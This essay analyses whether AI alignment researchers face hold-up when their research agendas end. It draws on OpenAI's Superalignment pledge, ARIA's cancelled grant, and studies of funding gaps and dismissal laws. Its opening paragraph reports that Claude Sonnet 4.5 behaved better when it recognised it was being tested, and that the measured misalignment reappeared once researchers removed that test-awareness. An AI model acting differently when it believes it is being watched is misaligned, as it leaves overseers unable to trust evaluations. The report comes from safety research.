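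One of its illustrations comes from Anthropic's safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The measured rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%, largely because the model had become better at recognising tests. Interpretability researchers compared the model's activations on two prompts, one about being in a test and one about talking to a real user. When they subtracted the difference from its activations during the tests, the rate rose to about 8%. Repairing a safety test is not traditional interpretability, but it required knowing how to read and change a model's activations.

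The claim about transfer comes from people who made the change and were urging others to follow. They supported it with examples and did not compare researchers' output before and after the change. Some team members' later work is consistent with the claim. By June 2026, Conmy, who co-wrote the March report, was trying to make Google's Gemini models better aligned through post-training, the later stages of training that shape a model's behaviour. Engels and other team members had traced many of Gemini's safety-relevant properties to one of those stages and were studying how to filter the examples used in it.

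These researchers stayed with the same employer, which had other work for them. People whose team closes may have to look for a job elsewhere. The DeepMind case is therefore some evidence of how well skills transfer between projects within a large company, but little evidence of what another employer would have offered, which determines a researcher's bargaining position.

The skills on the team's list are also broad. The list includes using autoencoders to explore a model's behaviour, but not choosing a dictionary's size or improving the trade-off between accuracy and the number of active features. Google DeepMind no longer considers lower reconstruction error a good measure of progress. The same researcher may therefore have a λ close to 1 for designing experiments and close to 0 for tuning autoencoders.

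Some of the tuning skill may have been worth less than people thought even inside the agenda. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of four leading designs found only 7–9% of those features, although the designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. In the model, this is a fall in v, the skill's value inside the agenda. A researcher who had spent two years improving reconstruction would lose a lot from that fall, but not because an employer had bargained too hard.

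### Losses when research funding stops

*Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) measured what happened to people when their laboratory's funding lapsed temporarily. Many American biomedical laboratories depend on the R01, a grant from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) that usually lasts four or five years. Its holder can then apply to renew it. The study covered only grants that the NIH renewed. For about a fifth of them, the new money started more than 30 days after the old grant ended.

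They used university payment records to identify everyone paid from a laboratory's NIH grants in the year before the R01 expired, and tax records to follow their careers. They then compared the changes for people in laboratories whose funding was interrupted with those for people in laboratories whose funding continued. The two groups had followed similar paths before the grants expired.

The main results cover about 4,200 people in laboratories with a single R01. An interruption in funding made them 3 percentage points more likely to have no recorded work in the United States over the next five years. Even in laboratories with continuous funding, the share without recorded work rose from 4.2% to 12.3%, and the extra 3 points are equal to nearly 40% of that rise. About half of the additional people without recorded US work appear to have left the country, and most had stopped publishing.

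Researchers whose funding was interrupted but who kept working in the United States earned about 20% less than those with continuous funding. This estimate leaves out anyone who had a year without US earnings, so it could be too high or too low. Researchers with interrupted funding were somewhat more likely to start a new university job but no more likely to start one in industry, so they do not seem to have left for better pay.

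Graduate students and postdoctoral researchers were the most likely to drop out of work, and their likelihood of doing so rose by 6.1 percentage points. Other staff who stayed in the American workforce had the largest fall in earnings, about a third, though this estimate is imprecise. Faculty showed no clear change in employment or earnings. Funding interruptions also did not affect employment in laboratories with more than one R01, which could move salaries to another grant.

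A 20% fall in earnings does not mean that λ was 0.8. The NIH renewed all of these grants, so the research continued and the skills it required were still useful. For a few weeks or months, though, the laboratory could not pay people. Some may have rushed into an unsuitable job or lost time at an important stage of their training, and either could lower their pay for years even if all their skills were portable.

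Faculty members probably had the most specialised knowledge, but they lost the least because universities generally kept employing them. The differences between groups therefore seem to reflect job security more than specialisation. A study would have to compare specialists and generalists with similar contracts in the same interrupted laboratories to isolate the effect of agenda-specific skill.

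### The pivot penalty

Hill, Yin and colleagues (*The Pivot Penalty in Research*, *Nature*, 2025) used millions of scientific papers and patents to study what happens to the quality of people's work when they change subject. For each paper, they compared the journals it cited with those its author had cited in recent work, and gave it a score from 0 (the same mix of journals) to 1 (no overlap).

About 7% of the papers that stayed closest to the author's earlier work were among the most cited 5% in their field and year, compared with about 2% of those that moved furthest from it. This gap appeared in almost every field and had widened over five decades. It also appeared when outside events, including the COVID-19 pandemic, had pushed researchers out of one area or drawn them into another, so it can't be explained only by people choosing to move when their work was going badly.

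The fall from 7% to 2% doesn't measure λ either. Citations depend partly on whether readers know the author, and a newcomer may be equally skilled but have fewer colleagues who follow the work. Newcomers also need time to learn the new subject, so a low score can reflect what they have yet to learn as well as skills they can no longer use. Finally, λ depends on the best available alternative use of a researcher's existing skills, which may not be a paper on an unfamiliar topic.

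The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), a review of an earlier version of the study, praised its data but raised other possible explanations for the results, including the timing of rewards and changes in what journals prefer. It also questioned the use of journals instead of fields to measure how far a researcher has moved. Journals may be too coarse a measure for alignment research. A researcher who moved from sparse autoencoders to linear probes would still cite many of the same venues, so the measured distance could be close to 0 even if years of specialised practice had become useless.

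Evidence from people at the start of their careers is more mixed. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) examines applicants to doctoral programmes who wanted to change discipline. An average-sized change was associated with a chance of admission roughly one percentage point lower and, among those who enrolled, a rate of graduation about 11% lower at any given time. But students who had moved further did not publish significantly less, and their early papers were not cited significantly less often. Some of the disadvantage of moving may therefore come from admissions committees and degree requirements, although the committees may also have admitted only the most able applicants who wanted to move.

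Changing topics may also be getting easier. According to *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (2026), the average pivot by senior authors, a measure of how far they moved, grew from 0.223 in 2022 to 0.256 in 2025, while that of junior authors hardly changed. If language models help people learn new subjects faster, researchers lose less when an agenda ends. But these figures don't measure how well researchers did after moving, and people may also have moved because AI had opened up new topics.

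### Competition between employers

A researcher's bargaining position depends on who else wants the skill while the agenda is still running. Suppose a second employer pursues the same agenda and could get a value of 9 from each unit of depth, compared with 10 at the first. The researcher can now ask for 9 before any bargaining starts. The two sides split only the remaining 1, so the researcher gets 9.5 instead of 7. If there is still a one-in-five chance that the agenda ends everywhere, leaving the skill worth 4, the expected return is

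0.8 × 9.5 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.4.

The best depth for the researcher and the first employer together is still 8.8, so the second employer has reduced the bargaining gap from 2.4 to 0.4.

Felli and Roberts (2000), in *Does Competition Solve the Hold-up Problem?*, showed that competition can remove the gap. In their model, workers invest in skills first and then bid for a smaller number of places at firms. To win a place, a worker must offer the firm at least as much as the runner-up would. Suppose a researcher would produce 100 at a laboratory, and the runner-up's best offer would leave the laboratory with 60. The researcher can match that offer and keep 40. If further study raises the researcher's output to 106, the runner-up's offer is still 60, so the researcher keeps 46. The researcher gets the whole gain from the extra study, as if β were 1.

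Workers in this model choose the right amount of skill for the position they get, but some may end up in the wrong position. One worker may train heavily just to win a better position and thereby discourage someone more suitable from preparing for it. Firms that invest before the bidding still invest too little, because a firm gains only what its investment would be worth with the runner-up worker. A laboratory could therefore underinvest in software for an agenda even when its researchers learn enough.

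The model leaves out the cost of searching for a job and assumes that firms accept the best bid. The only laboratory pursuing an agenda could refuse the best bid and ask for more, knowing that the researcher's next-best job would make little use of the skill. Felli and Roberts describe a related result by Cole, Mailath and Postlewaite, in which workers and firms invest efficiently if at least two workers, or two firms, have identical natural characteristics. Investment can then be efficient even when the skill is specific to a small group of employers, provided it is general within that group.

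Interpretability comes fairly close to this condition. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) has authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research, FAR AI, EleutherAI, Harvard and MIT, and at least one had since moved to Anthropic, according to a note in the paper. Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability, has used it to look for signs of Alzheimer's disease and to reduce false statements by language models.

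A theorist on the tiny learning-theoretic agenda has much less protection. Universities and AI companies may compete for the theorist's general mathematical skills, which improves the theorist's outside option, but they will not pay for skills that only the agenda uses. The employer or funder can therefore bargain over the full value of those skills.

Competition among employers for specialists can weaken quickly, even in a large field. Smith and colleagues published negative results on sparse autoencoders and suggested that the field had put too much into them. If other employers agree, their offers to specialists in the method will fall just as those specialists start looking for new jobs.

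## Alignment teams and agendas that were closed

Since 2024 OpenAI has closed at least three teams concerned with the long-term effects of advanced AI. In 2025 a British government agency dropped an £18 million grant for AI safety research close to the application deadline. Researchers therefore have reason to expect that some agendas will end early, but whether they should also fear hold-up depends on why the agendas ended. Lack of money ended the planned mentorship programme for the learning-theoretic agenda, and Google DeepMind turned away from sparse autoencoders after its own tests went badly, so neither was a case of hold-up. OpenAI's Superalignment team is harder to classify, because the company had publicly promised to support it.

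### The 20% pledge

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced the Superalignment team on 5 July 2023. The team was led by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. It aimed to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then run it on a very large scale. To trust that system, the team would first need ways to use AI to evaluate other AI, to search automatically for bad behaviour and its internal causes, and to check that these methods could catch models deliberately trained to misbehave.

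All this would take a lot of computing power, or "compute", and OpenAI said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. In the same announcement, it advertised jobs and urged successful machine-learning researchers who had never worked on alignment to switch to it. The pledge gave them a reason to expect that the agenda would last.

Half a dozen people familiar with the team spoke to *Fortune* for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024). One of them said that OpenAI never explained how it would calculate the 20% it had pledged. The pledge could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the last year. If the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could supply 100 units a year, the team's allocation would have been as follows.

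| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 5% every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Mostly in the last year | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 |

In the first year, OpenAI could have given the team either 20 units or 1 and said it was keeping its promise.

The pledge also covered only compute "secured to date", meaning what OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI's compute later grew fivefold, the pledged 20% would be only 4% of the new total. The announcement also did not clearly reserve the compute for the new team, so it is hard to see what a court could have enforced. OpenAI called the team its chief bet in basic research but said it expected many other teams to contribute.

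### What the team received

According to Kahn's sources, OpenAI never set aside the promised compute, so the team relied on the company's ordinary budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute between reviews, but senior executives routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, passed on the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. All the sources agreed that the team never got close to 20%. In December 2023 it published experiments in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, but it lacked the compute for its more ambitious ideas.

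According to a summary by Tech Brew, a later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at about 1 or 2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware. That is far below what most people would have understood by the pledge, but it would fit the last row of the table, at least for the first year.

Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024. Leike wrote that the team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled for compute. OpenAI then told the remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team ten months into a planned four-year project and moving them to other parts of the company. In written testimony to the US Senate that September, former OpenAI researcher William Saunders (2024) said that the leaders and many key researchers had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed.

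OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. But Sam Altman, its chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, publicly thanked Leike and described an approach to safety that put much more weight on testing the models OpenAI was then developing than on theories about how to make future ones safe. Holmes reports in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that the company also said it had moved the team's researchers into its wider research division so that they would no longer work in isolation.

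In a letter published by Senator Schatz's office (2024), US senators asked whether OpenAI still planned to honour the pledge. On 1 August 2024 Altman wrote that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts "across the entire company", as NDTV reported. This fits the announcement's line about many teams contributing. But the original pledge was for research on controlling AI much smarter than people, while "safety efforts" could include work on ordinary products.

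### Why did the team close?

Kahn's sources disagreed about when the compute shortage began. Five said it grew worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and then, after a staff revolt, took him back. Sutskever had voted for the dismissal and never returned to work, so the team lost the only member with enough influence to get it more compute. The sixth source said the team had been short of compute from the start. If that is right, OpenAI was withholding compute even while Sutskever, its chief scientist, led the team, and his absence can explain only part of the shortage.

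Scientific failure is a weaker explanation because Altman and Brockman did not point to any result that counted against the team's approach, whereas Google DeepMind's researchers did when they gave up theirs. Altman and Brockman may still have sincerely believed that testing current models would teach them more, and OpenAI had warned in 2023 that its research priorities would change. OpenAI also still had compute, but it had other uses for it.

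The case has some features of hold-up. OpenAI attracted people with a promise, then gave them much less than they expected once they had committed. Compute is part of what a researcher gets from the bargain, and it also affects the value of the skill itself, since knowing how to design a large experiment is of little use without the chips to run it.

However, hold-up involves bargaining, and no source describes OpenAI asking the team for anything in return for compute. OpenAI seems to have wanted the chips for other work, which is closer to the cancellation gap. The spillover gap probably contributed too, because OpenAI had promised to share the team's results widely and to help make other companies' models safe. Much of the benefit would have gone to outsiders, while OpenAI paid for all the compute.

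How much the researchers lost is also uncertain. Some had come from OpenAI's earlier alignment team, but new recruits had less than a year to specialise, and other organisations were working on several of the same problems. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at the company, estimated that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most economically valuable work) were still there by August 2024. Kokotajlo thought people were "individually giving up". But he also said that some of those who stayed had joined teams where they could continue with similar projects, so parts of the agenda continued after the team closed.

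The terms for leaving may have weakened the researchers' bargaining position by making it costly to quit. Kahn reported that departing staff who refused to sign an agreement never to criticise OpenAI would lose shares they had already earned. Altman said that the company had never taken back anyone's shares and was changing the agreements. The terms also affect the quality of the evidence, because Kahn's sources stayed anonymous partly for fear of losing shares.

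### Other teams at OpenAI

Being offered another job does not protect a researcher if the job has no use for their skills. Rosie Campbell worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, which the company dissolved at the end of 2024. Campbell testified in court in May 2026 that team members could look for other posts at OpenAI. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), Campbell saw none that would allow a focus on the same kind of work, and left. This is one person's first-hand experience, and it illustrates how an employer can keep paying everyone but still end the work they had prepared for.

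OpenAI created its Mission Alignment team in September 2024, under Joshua Achiam, to promote the company's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Its work was less similar to Superalignment's than its name suggests. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* revealed that OpenAI had closed the team and moved its seven employees to other teams. Achiam became "chief futurist". This had happened by 12 February 2026, the date of Panda's report, *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as ‘Chief Futurist’* (2026).

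Promoting a company's mission is not a research agenda in the sense used here. It does not necessarily require special methods that take years to learn, and people who explain a mission well can probably do similar work elsewhere. There is also no report that OpenAI promised to keep the team going or give it particular resources. The closure may have made staff doubt OpenAI's priorities, but it is weak evidence of hold-up.

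A third example is disputed. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI denied this, but that both sides agreed senior staff in existing teams now had separate responsibility for areas such as biological and cyber risks. Nobody appeared to have lost a job.

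Specialists in biological risk can still use their skills in this arrangement, perhaps more effectively, because they work beside the people who build the models. TNW pointed out that a central team's warnings are sometimes filed away and not acted on. But without a central team, nobody is responsible for the whole subject, and skills in comparing different kinds of risk may matter less. Whether a team still formally exists doesn't show how useful its members' knowledge is.

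### A grant that ARIA cancelled

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious research for the British government, has a £59 million programme called *Safeguarded AI*. The programme aims to give AI-produced code and control systems mathematical guarantees that they will work correctly and safely. It originally had three parts: building software for mathematical modelling and proof, setting up a new team to develop AI systems that could use that software, and testing the results in practical settings.

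For the second part, ARIA (2025) offered a single £18 million grant to an organisation that would host the entire research agenda. ARIA had already funded up to five teams for three and a half months to write full proposals, according to an archived call on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. Others could apply at their own expense by 1 October 2025, but ARIA then stopped the competition.

David Dalrymple, the programme's director, explained why in the ARIA interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). The leading AI models had improved faster than Dalrymple expected, so many of the abilities the new team would have worked on seemed likely to arrive soon anyway. Dalrymple had come to think ARIA would probably select none of the applicants. On hearing this, ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping at once, and the chief executive agreed.

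If Dalrymple's forecast was sound, the cancellation was justified on the merits. In the model, the skills needed for the second part had lost value inside the agenda, and both the researchers and the funder would have been wrong to keep investing as much in them. ARIA gained nothing by bargaining with the applicants, and stopping early saved them further work on a competition that probably nobody would win. Still, some applicants had spent months on their proposals, and ARIA had no obligation to compensate those who had applied without its support.

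ARIA later also cancelled the second phase of the practical trials because it now wanted to focus on cybersecurity. One of the programme's original assumptions, that developers might keep powerful and potentially dangerous AI from the public, had turned out to be false. The trials already under way would continue to their scheduled end, and ARIA was considering extensions for a few teams that had made exceptional progress.

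Researchers with signed contracts could thus finish the work those contracts covered, but those who had specialised in the hope of a second phase had no such protection. In the same change of plan, ARIA expanded the first part of the programme, the software for modelling and proof, which presumably made skills in that area more valuable.

### Unwritten promises and new leaders

An organisation's leaders often give assurances that are not in any contract. A research director may sincerely tell a new recruit that the agenda is safe for five years, but the recruit then has to consider how long the director will stay, since a successor may not keep that promise.

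This problem is central to *Breach of Trust in Hostile Takeovers* (Shleifer and Summers, 1988), which argues that employees who learn skills that suit only one company have to trust it to reward them, and that its owners can later profit by breaking that trust.

Concern for their reputation may deter owners from breaking promises to employees, but only while a good reputation is worth more than the money they would save. Shleifer and Summers therefore argued that owners deliberately choose managers who will keep promises even when it doesn't pay. For example, someone who has worked at a company for 20 or 30 years before running it has usually received help from many colleagues and feels obligated to them. Owners also make such managers hard to remove, because employees would otherwise have little reason to trust them.

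A hostile takeover, in which a buyer gains control against the managers' wishes, removes these people. The buyer made none of the promises and can refuse to keep them. The gain may be large. In one example, a company has annual sales of $100, pays $70 in wages and $20 for materials, and makes a $10 profit. Paying its workers 5% more than it has to costs $3.50 a year, about a third of its profit. A buyer who cuts the extra pay therefore increases the company's value considerably without making it more productive.

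Broken trust can also waste skills that both sides would have liked to use. Shleifer and Summers imagined flight attendants whose airline had agreed to pay them $15 an hour. The airline's new owner values their work at $10 an hour, and they could earn $5 elsewhere. Any wage between $5 and $10 would leave both sides better off than if the attendants left. But only the owner knows that their work is worth $10. The attendants may not believe it, hold out for more and leave, and the airline then replaces them with people whose work is worth only $5 an hour.

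The damage may spread to other organisations, as their employees see what happened and become less willing to rely on similar promises. Shleifer and Summers also noted that a takeover pays off in this way only if it comes as a surprise, because employees who expected it would not have trusted the old managers' promises.

Later evidence suggests that breaking promises was not the main source of profit in takeovers. Bhagat, Shleifer and Vishny (1990) concluded that the likely sources were savings from combining operations, greater market power and possibly overpayment by buyers. Layoffs accounted for some of the gains. The theory may therefore explain fewer takeovers, but employees can lose just as much if new owners break promises while pursuing these other aims.

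Nobody took over OpenAI in 2023, and Altman ran the company both when it made the pledge and when it closed the team. The theory fits better if the important manager was Sutskever, who was committed to the agenda and had the standing to defend it. According to Kahn's five sources, the team's position got worse when Sutskever stopped working there. Other teams also had much to gain, because a fifth of the company's compute would have been far more valuable to them than any saving on 25 salaries.

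OpenAI's safety staff have since had several more changes of leadership. TNW reported that the company put its safety and research teams under one leader in July 2026. Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems since 2024, was leaving. By August, Achiam and the company's head of ethics had also left, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). Axios' sources mostly attributed that summer's wider executive changes to strategy and weak performance. An understanding reached with a manager in 2024 may have been worth little two years later, though there is no evidence that the new leaders broke particular promises to researchers.

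At ARIA, by contrast, Dalrymple both designed the programme and chose to stop the competition, so a change of director cannot explain that decision. When Dalrymple became an adviser in 2026, the new director, Nora Ammann, left the contracts, funding and objectives for the modelling software unchanged. Ammann had helped run the programme since before it began, and written contracts covered the work.

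### When nobody can replace the researcher

A researcher can hold up an organisation too. Suppose a laboratory has built software and collected data that only one researcher knows how to use. The agenda is worth 100 a year to the laboratory with this researcher and 30 without, because a successor would need a long time to learn the methods. The researcher can threaten to leave and demand part of the 70 difference. If they split the 70 equally, the researcher gets 35 a year more than the next-best job would offer.

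A laboratory that foresees this may spend less on the software or avoid agendas that depend on one expert. Meanwhile, the researcher has a reason to become even harder to replace, for example by leaving methods undocumented or preferring techniques that colleagues don't understand. This increases the researcher's bargaining power without improving the research.

Training a second person reduces the threat. If a colleague could keep the agenda going at a value of 80 a year, only 20 would be at stake. But two people then have to learn the same difficult material, and in a very small field the second may be hard to find. Ammann filled this role at ARIA, which helped it change directors without interrupting the work. ARIA's cancelled grant would have carried more risk, because after a few years the one organisation hosting the agenda might have been the only group able to continue it, and could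 have asked for more money on that basis.

Sutskever and Leike do not seem to have had such power. They complained but did not get the compute they wanted, and OpenAI closed their team when they resigned. OpenAI's staff as a whole had much more influence in November 2023, when their revolt helped bring Altman back. A mass departure would have hurt the company far more than losing any one specialist.

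Measures that protect an agenda can also create this kind of dependence. Shleifer and Summers describe managers who are hard to dismiss, which lets them keep their promises but also lets them continue projects that are no longer useful. In one example, a railway's managers keep extending the tracks at a loss because the employees need the work. A research director who could never be overruled might keep a failing agenda going for the same reason.

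### The missing count

These cases don't show how likely an agenda is to survive. They attracted attention because something went wrong, and most come from one company. Nobody seems to have tracked a full set of alignment agendas from the start to see which ones continued. The survival rate depends heavily on how many agendas there were in total. If four closed within two years, the chance of surviving a single year would be about 71% with 8 agendas and about 95% with 40.

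Arb Research's list of dozens of agendas could be a starting point for such a count. Someone would have to record every year whether each agenda was still running and find out why any had stopped. They would also have to decide what counts as an ending, since researchers sometimes take an agenda with them to another team.

Even a complete count of closed teams and agendas would miss much of the hold-up. An organisation that bargains down a researcher's compute, credit or pay usually wants the work to continue, so the agenda would be counted as still open.

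## Evidence that job security changes what people learn

To test the theory directly, someone would have to protect one group of researchers from hold-up, leave a similar group unprotected, and compare what each learned. Nobody seems to have done this with alignment researchers. The closest evidence comes from the United States, where some state courts began penalising employers in the 1970s for dismissing people in bad faith. Economists have compared patents from before and after these rulings.

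### The good-faith exception

Most American employees work "at will", which means their employer can dismiss them at any time without giving a reason. State courts have created three exceptions. The public-policy exception protects people who, for example, refuse to break the law for their employer. The implied-contract exception applies when an employer has suggested it would dismiss people only for a good reason. The good-faith exception goes furthest, because it allows employees to sue over a dismissal in bad faith even if the employer never suggested the job would last.

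Courts in 13 states adopted the good-faith exception between 1974 and 1998, and two of those states later dropped it. In California between 1980 and 1986, employees won 68% of wrongful-discharge trials, and the average award was $650,000, about 18 times their average salary.

Acharya, Baghai and Subramanian (2012), in *Wrongful Discharge Laws and Innovation*, argue that the exception protects inventors from hold-up. Their example is a 2010 lawsuit in which each side in effect accused the other of hold-up. Two video game developers, Jason West and Vince Zampella, alleged that Activision had dismissed them weeks before it owed them royalties on a game with more than $1 billion in sales. Activision countersued, alleging that they had threatened to stop production of the game to get more control.

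In Acharya and colleagues' model, a firm that dismisses an inventor can still get a share b of the project's value. The inventor can then sue, and with probability µ wins damages worth a share c. If the two sides stay together they gain the remaining 1 − b, which they split equally. The inventor's share is therefore

(1 − b)/2 + µc.

If b is 0.6 and there is no legal protection, the inventor gets 20% of the value. A 50% chance of winning damages worth 40% of the value raises that share to 40%. The threat of a lawsuit is enough to change the bargain, even if the firm dismisses no one. In the model of agenda-specific skill, such a law would raise β.

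Acharya and colleagues matched patents from 1971 to 1999 to 5,698 publicly listed companies. They compared how firms' patenting changed after their state adopted the exception with how it changed over the same years for firms in states that had not adopted it. Courts adopted it in different years, so a single national event cannot easily explain the results. They also controlled for each firm's size and research spending, the state's economy and universities, and regional trends.

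After a state adopted the good-faith exception, its firms' annual patents rose by 12.2% and citations to those patents by 18.8%, relative to firms elsewhere. The increase appeared only in industries that patent a lot, and only became consistently visible in the second year after the ruling. The implied-contract exception had no clear effect. The public-policy exception was associated with smaller rises of 6.7% in patents and 8.2% in citations. These are harder to attribute to hold-up, since refusing to break the law has little to do with bargaining over an invention.

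Acharya and colleagues tested several other explanations.

| Possible explanation | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Courts acted where innovation was already changing | Whether earlier patenting predicted adoption | It did not, though richer states adopted sooner |
| California and Massachusetts account for the rise | Leave out both states | Similar rise elsewhere |
| Firms were developing machines to replace workers | Look for higher research spending | No clear change |
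| A federal patent court created in 1982 encouraged patenting | Analyse the years before and after 1982 separately | Similar rise in both periods |
| Firms patented more of the same work to keep it from their staff | Count citations per patent | They rose as well |
| States also differed in how strictly they stopped people from joining rivals | Allow for these rules, or leave out states that changed them | The rise remained |

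These checks make it more likely that the rulings caused the increase, but they don't show that anyone learned more. Acharya and colleagues measured effort by patents per employee and per dollar of research spending, which rose by 12.3% and 12.9%. Total patents rose by almost the same percentage, so these figures mainly indicate that staff numbers and research budgets hardly changed. The extra patents could have come from harder work, deeper knowledge or a different choice of projects.

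A law against unfair dismissal also makes it safer to fail. An inventor who is harder to dismiss may attempt riskier work even if the firm has never bargained hard with its employees. Some of the rise could therefore reflect insurance against failure, which is separate from hold-up in the model.

Bena, Ortiz-Molina and Simintzi offer another explanation in *Shielding Firm Value* (2019). They found that firms facing higher dismissal costs developed cheaper production methods, especially in industries where wages made up much of the total cost. Acharya and colleagues' check on research spending does not rule this out, because a firm can redirect its research without spending more.

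The estimate could also be wrong because the effect seems to have grown for years after each ruling. Comparisons of this kind can use states that adopted the exception early as a baseline for states that adopted it later, even though patenting in the early states may still be rising.

In a companion study, *Labor Laws and Innovation* (2013), Acharya and colleagues examined changes in national law in the United States, Britain, France and Germany. Stricter dismissal laws were associated with more innovation, while other labour laws were not. This would be expected if the threat of dismissal is what matters. But with only four countries, it is difficult to rule out other national changes as the cause.

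### What protected inventors worked on

Wehrheim, Melero and Palomeras (2025), in *The Paradox of Inventors' Job Security*, came closer to measuring depth by examining the knowledge behind each invention. They followed inventors through patent records as states adopted wrongful-discharge laws between 1980 and 1999. Inventors who gained protection drew more heavily on technologies that their firms had developed. Their inventions became less novel but more valuable to their employers.

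The study covered about 82,000 inventors at publicly traded companies, according to *What kind of innovation do you want to create?* (Wehrheim, 2026), an article for managers. Wehrheim describes an engineer at a consumer goods company who could either improve the company's own equipment and past products or work with general technologies that many employers use. The first option requires long study of how that company works and does little for the engineer's prospects elsewhere. A secure job makes this option less risky, while an engineer who might soon be looking for work has reason to prefer the second. A researcher choosing between agenda-specific and portable skills faces a similar decision.

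This is the best available evidence that security changes the kind of knowledge people acquire. Wehrheim gives the direction of the changes but not their size, so it is unclear how much depth the laws added. Patents also record what an invention used, but an inventor can build on a company's technology without understanding it well. Some of the change may have come from managers, who might give more company-specific projects to people they expect to keep.

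Even if inventors did learn more, hold-up may not have been the reason. Wehrheim and colleagues argue that job security made inventors more likely to stay with their employer. In the model this is a rise in p, and researchers would respond to it even if they didn't fear unfair bargaining. The laws may also have raised β, as Acharya and colleagues suggest. With the numbers from the worked example, either change could produce the same increase in depth.

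| What changes | Researcher's choice | Joint optimum | Bargaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.4 | 8.8 | 2.4 |
| β rises from 0.5 to 0.6 | 6.88 | 8.8 | 1.92 |
| p rises from 0.8 to 0.96 | 6.88 | 9.76 | 2.88 |

As before, a higher β narrows the gap and a higher p widens it. Patent data that show only an increase in firm-specific knowledge cannot distinguish the two cases.

### More citations but less novelty

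Acharya and colleagues write that the laws encouraged "mould-breaking" projects, while Wehrheim and colleagues found that protected inventors produced less novel ones. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured different things. Citations show how heavily later inventors built on a patent, so a thorough improvement to a familiar technology can attract many citations while a very unusual invention attracts none.

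Some of the citations may also come from inside the same firm. If inventors rely more on their employer's technologies, the firm's patents will tend to cite one another more often. This could explain part of the 18.8% rise even if the work became no more valuable to outsiders.

The two studies also covered different groups. Acharya and colleagues counted all of a firm's patents, while Wehrheim and colleagues looked at people whose job was research and development. Wehrheim notes that job protection has a different effect on other employees, who become more willing to propose inventions when they can't be fired for failing. A firm's patent count could therefore rise partly because of employees who weren't hired to invent.

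Both sets of results are consistent with job security leading people to invest more in what their employer needs. They are harder to reconcile on whether this leads to breakthroughs, where Wehrheim and colleagues' measure of novelty is more relevant than citations.

*Holdup, Knowledge Transferability, and Productivity* (Ekinci and Wehrheim, 2024) models workers who take useful knowledge with them when they move to a competing firm. In their model, higher firing costs reduce the firm's ability to hold up the worker, and so increase effort, provided that enough of the knowledge is useful to competitors. The simple model of agenda-specific skill implies the opposite, since the gap it predicts is largest when λ is low. If Ekinci and Wehrheim are right, protection against dismissal might do more for a specialist in sparse autoencoders, whom several laboratories could employ, than for a theorist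 whose methods only three people use.

Economists can measure this difference only roughly in patent data. In a related study of inventors' job changes, Ekinci (2023) measured how transferable an inventor's knowledge was partly by counting the people the inventor had filed patents with. That number could also reflect seniority or team size.

### When protection reduces innovation or training

In another study of the American laws, published in 2007, David Autor, William Kerr and Adriana Kugler reported that wrongful-discharge protection reduced the entry of new firms and led manufacturing plants to change their methods in ways that lowered productivity. Acharya and colleagues, by contrast, found that the good-faith exception increased the number of establishments created by new firms by 12.4%. They point out that the 2007 study concentrated on large, surviving manufacturing plants and so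 would miss many innovative firms. They also note that the fall in productivity was no longer statistically significant after allowing for permanent differences between plants, and that output per worker rose.

The effect of job protection may also depend on whether a firm leads or lags behind its competitors. *Penalizing the Underdogs?* reports that employment protection laws reduced innovation at lagging firms, mainly because those firms produced fewer radical inventions. Some leading firms in slow-moving industries innovated slightly more. A lagging firm may need to try new people and resources quickly, and protection makes this harder. A laboratory that wants to leave an unpromising agenda could have the same difficulty.

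Under Italian law, dismissal rules were stricter for firms with more than 15 employees. In *Employment Protection, Temporary Contracts and Firm-Provided Training*, Bratti, Conti and Sulis (2018) compared firms just below and just above this limit, which should otherwise be similar. The stricter rules were associated with about 1.5 to 1.9 fewer trained workers per firm, a reduction of 16 to 20%.

In 2012 Italy relaxed the rules for the larger firms. *Employment protection and firm-provided training in dual labour markets* (2021), by the same economists, found that the number of trained workers in firms just above the 15-employee limit then rose by about 1.5. Training moved in the opposite direction when the law was loosened, so some other difference between firms above and below the limit is less likely to explain the first result.

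These findings go against a theory by Daron Acemoglu and Jörn-Steffen Pischke, which Bratti and colleagues cite. In the theory, protection gives firms more reason to train people, because the firm and the worker have more to gain from staying together. But Italian employers could avoid the strict rules by hiring people on temporary contracts. Firms above the limit used more of these contracts and had higher staff turnover, and temporary workers received less training.

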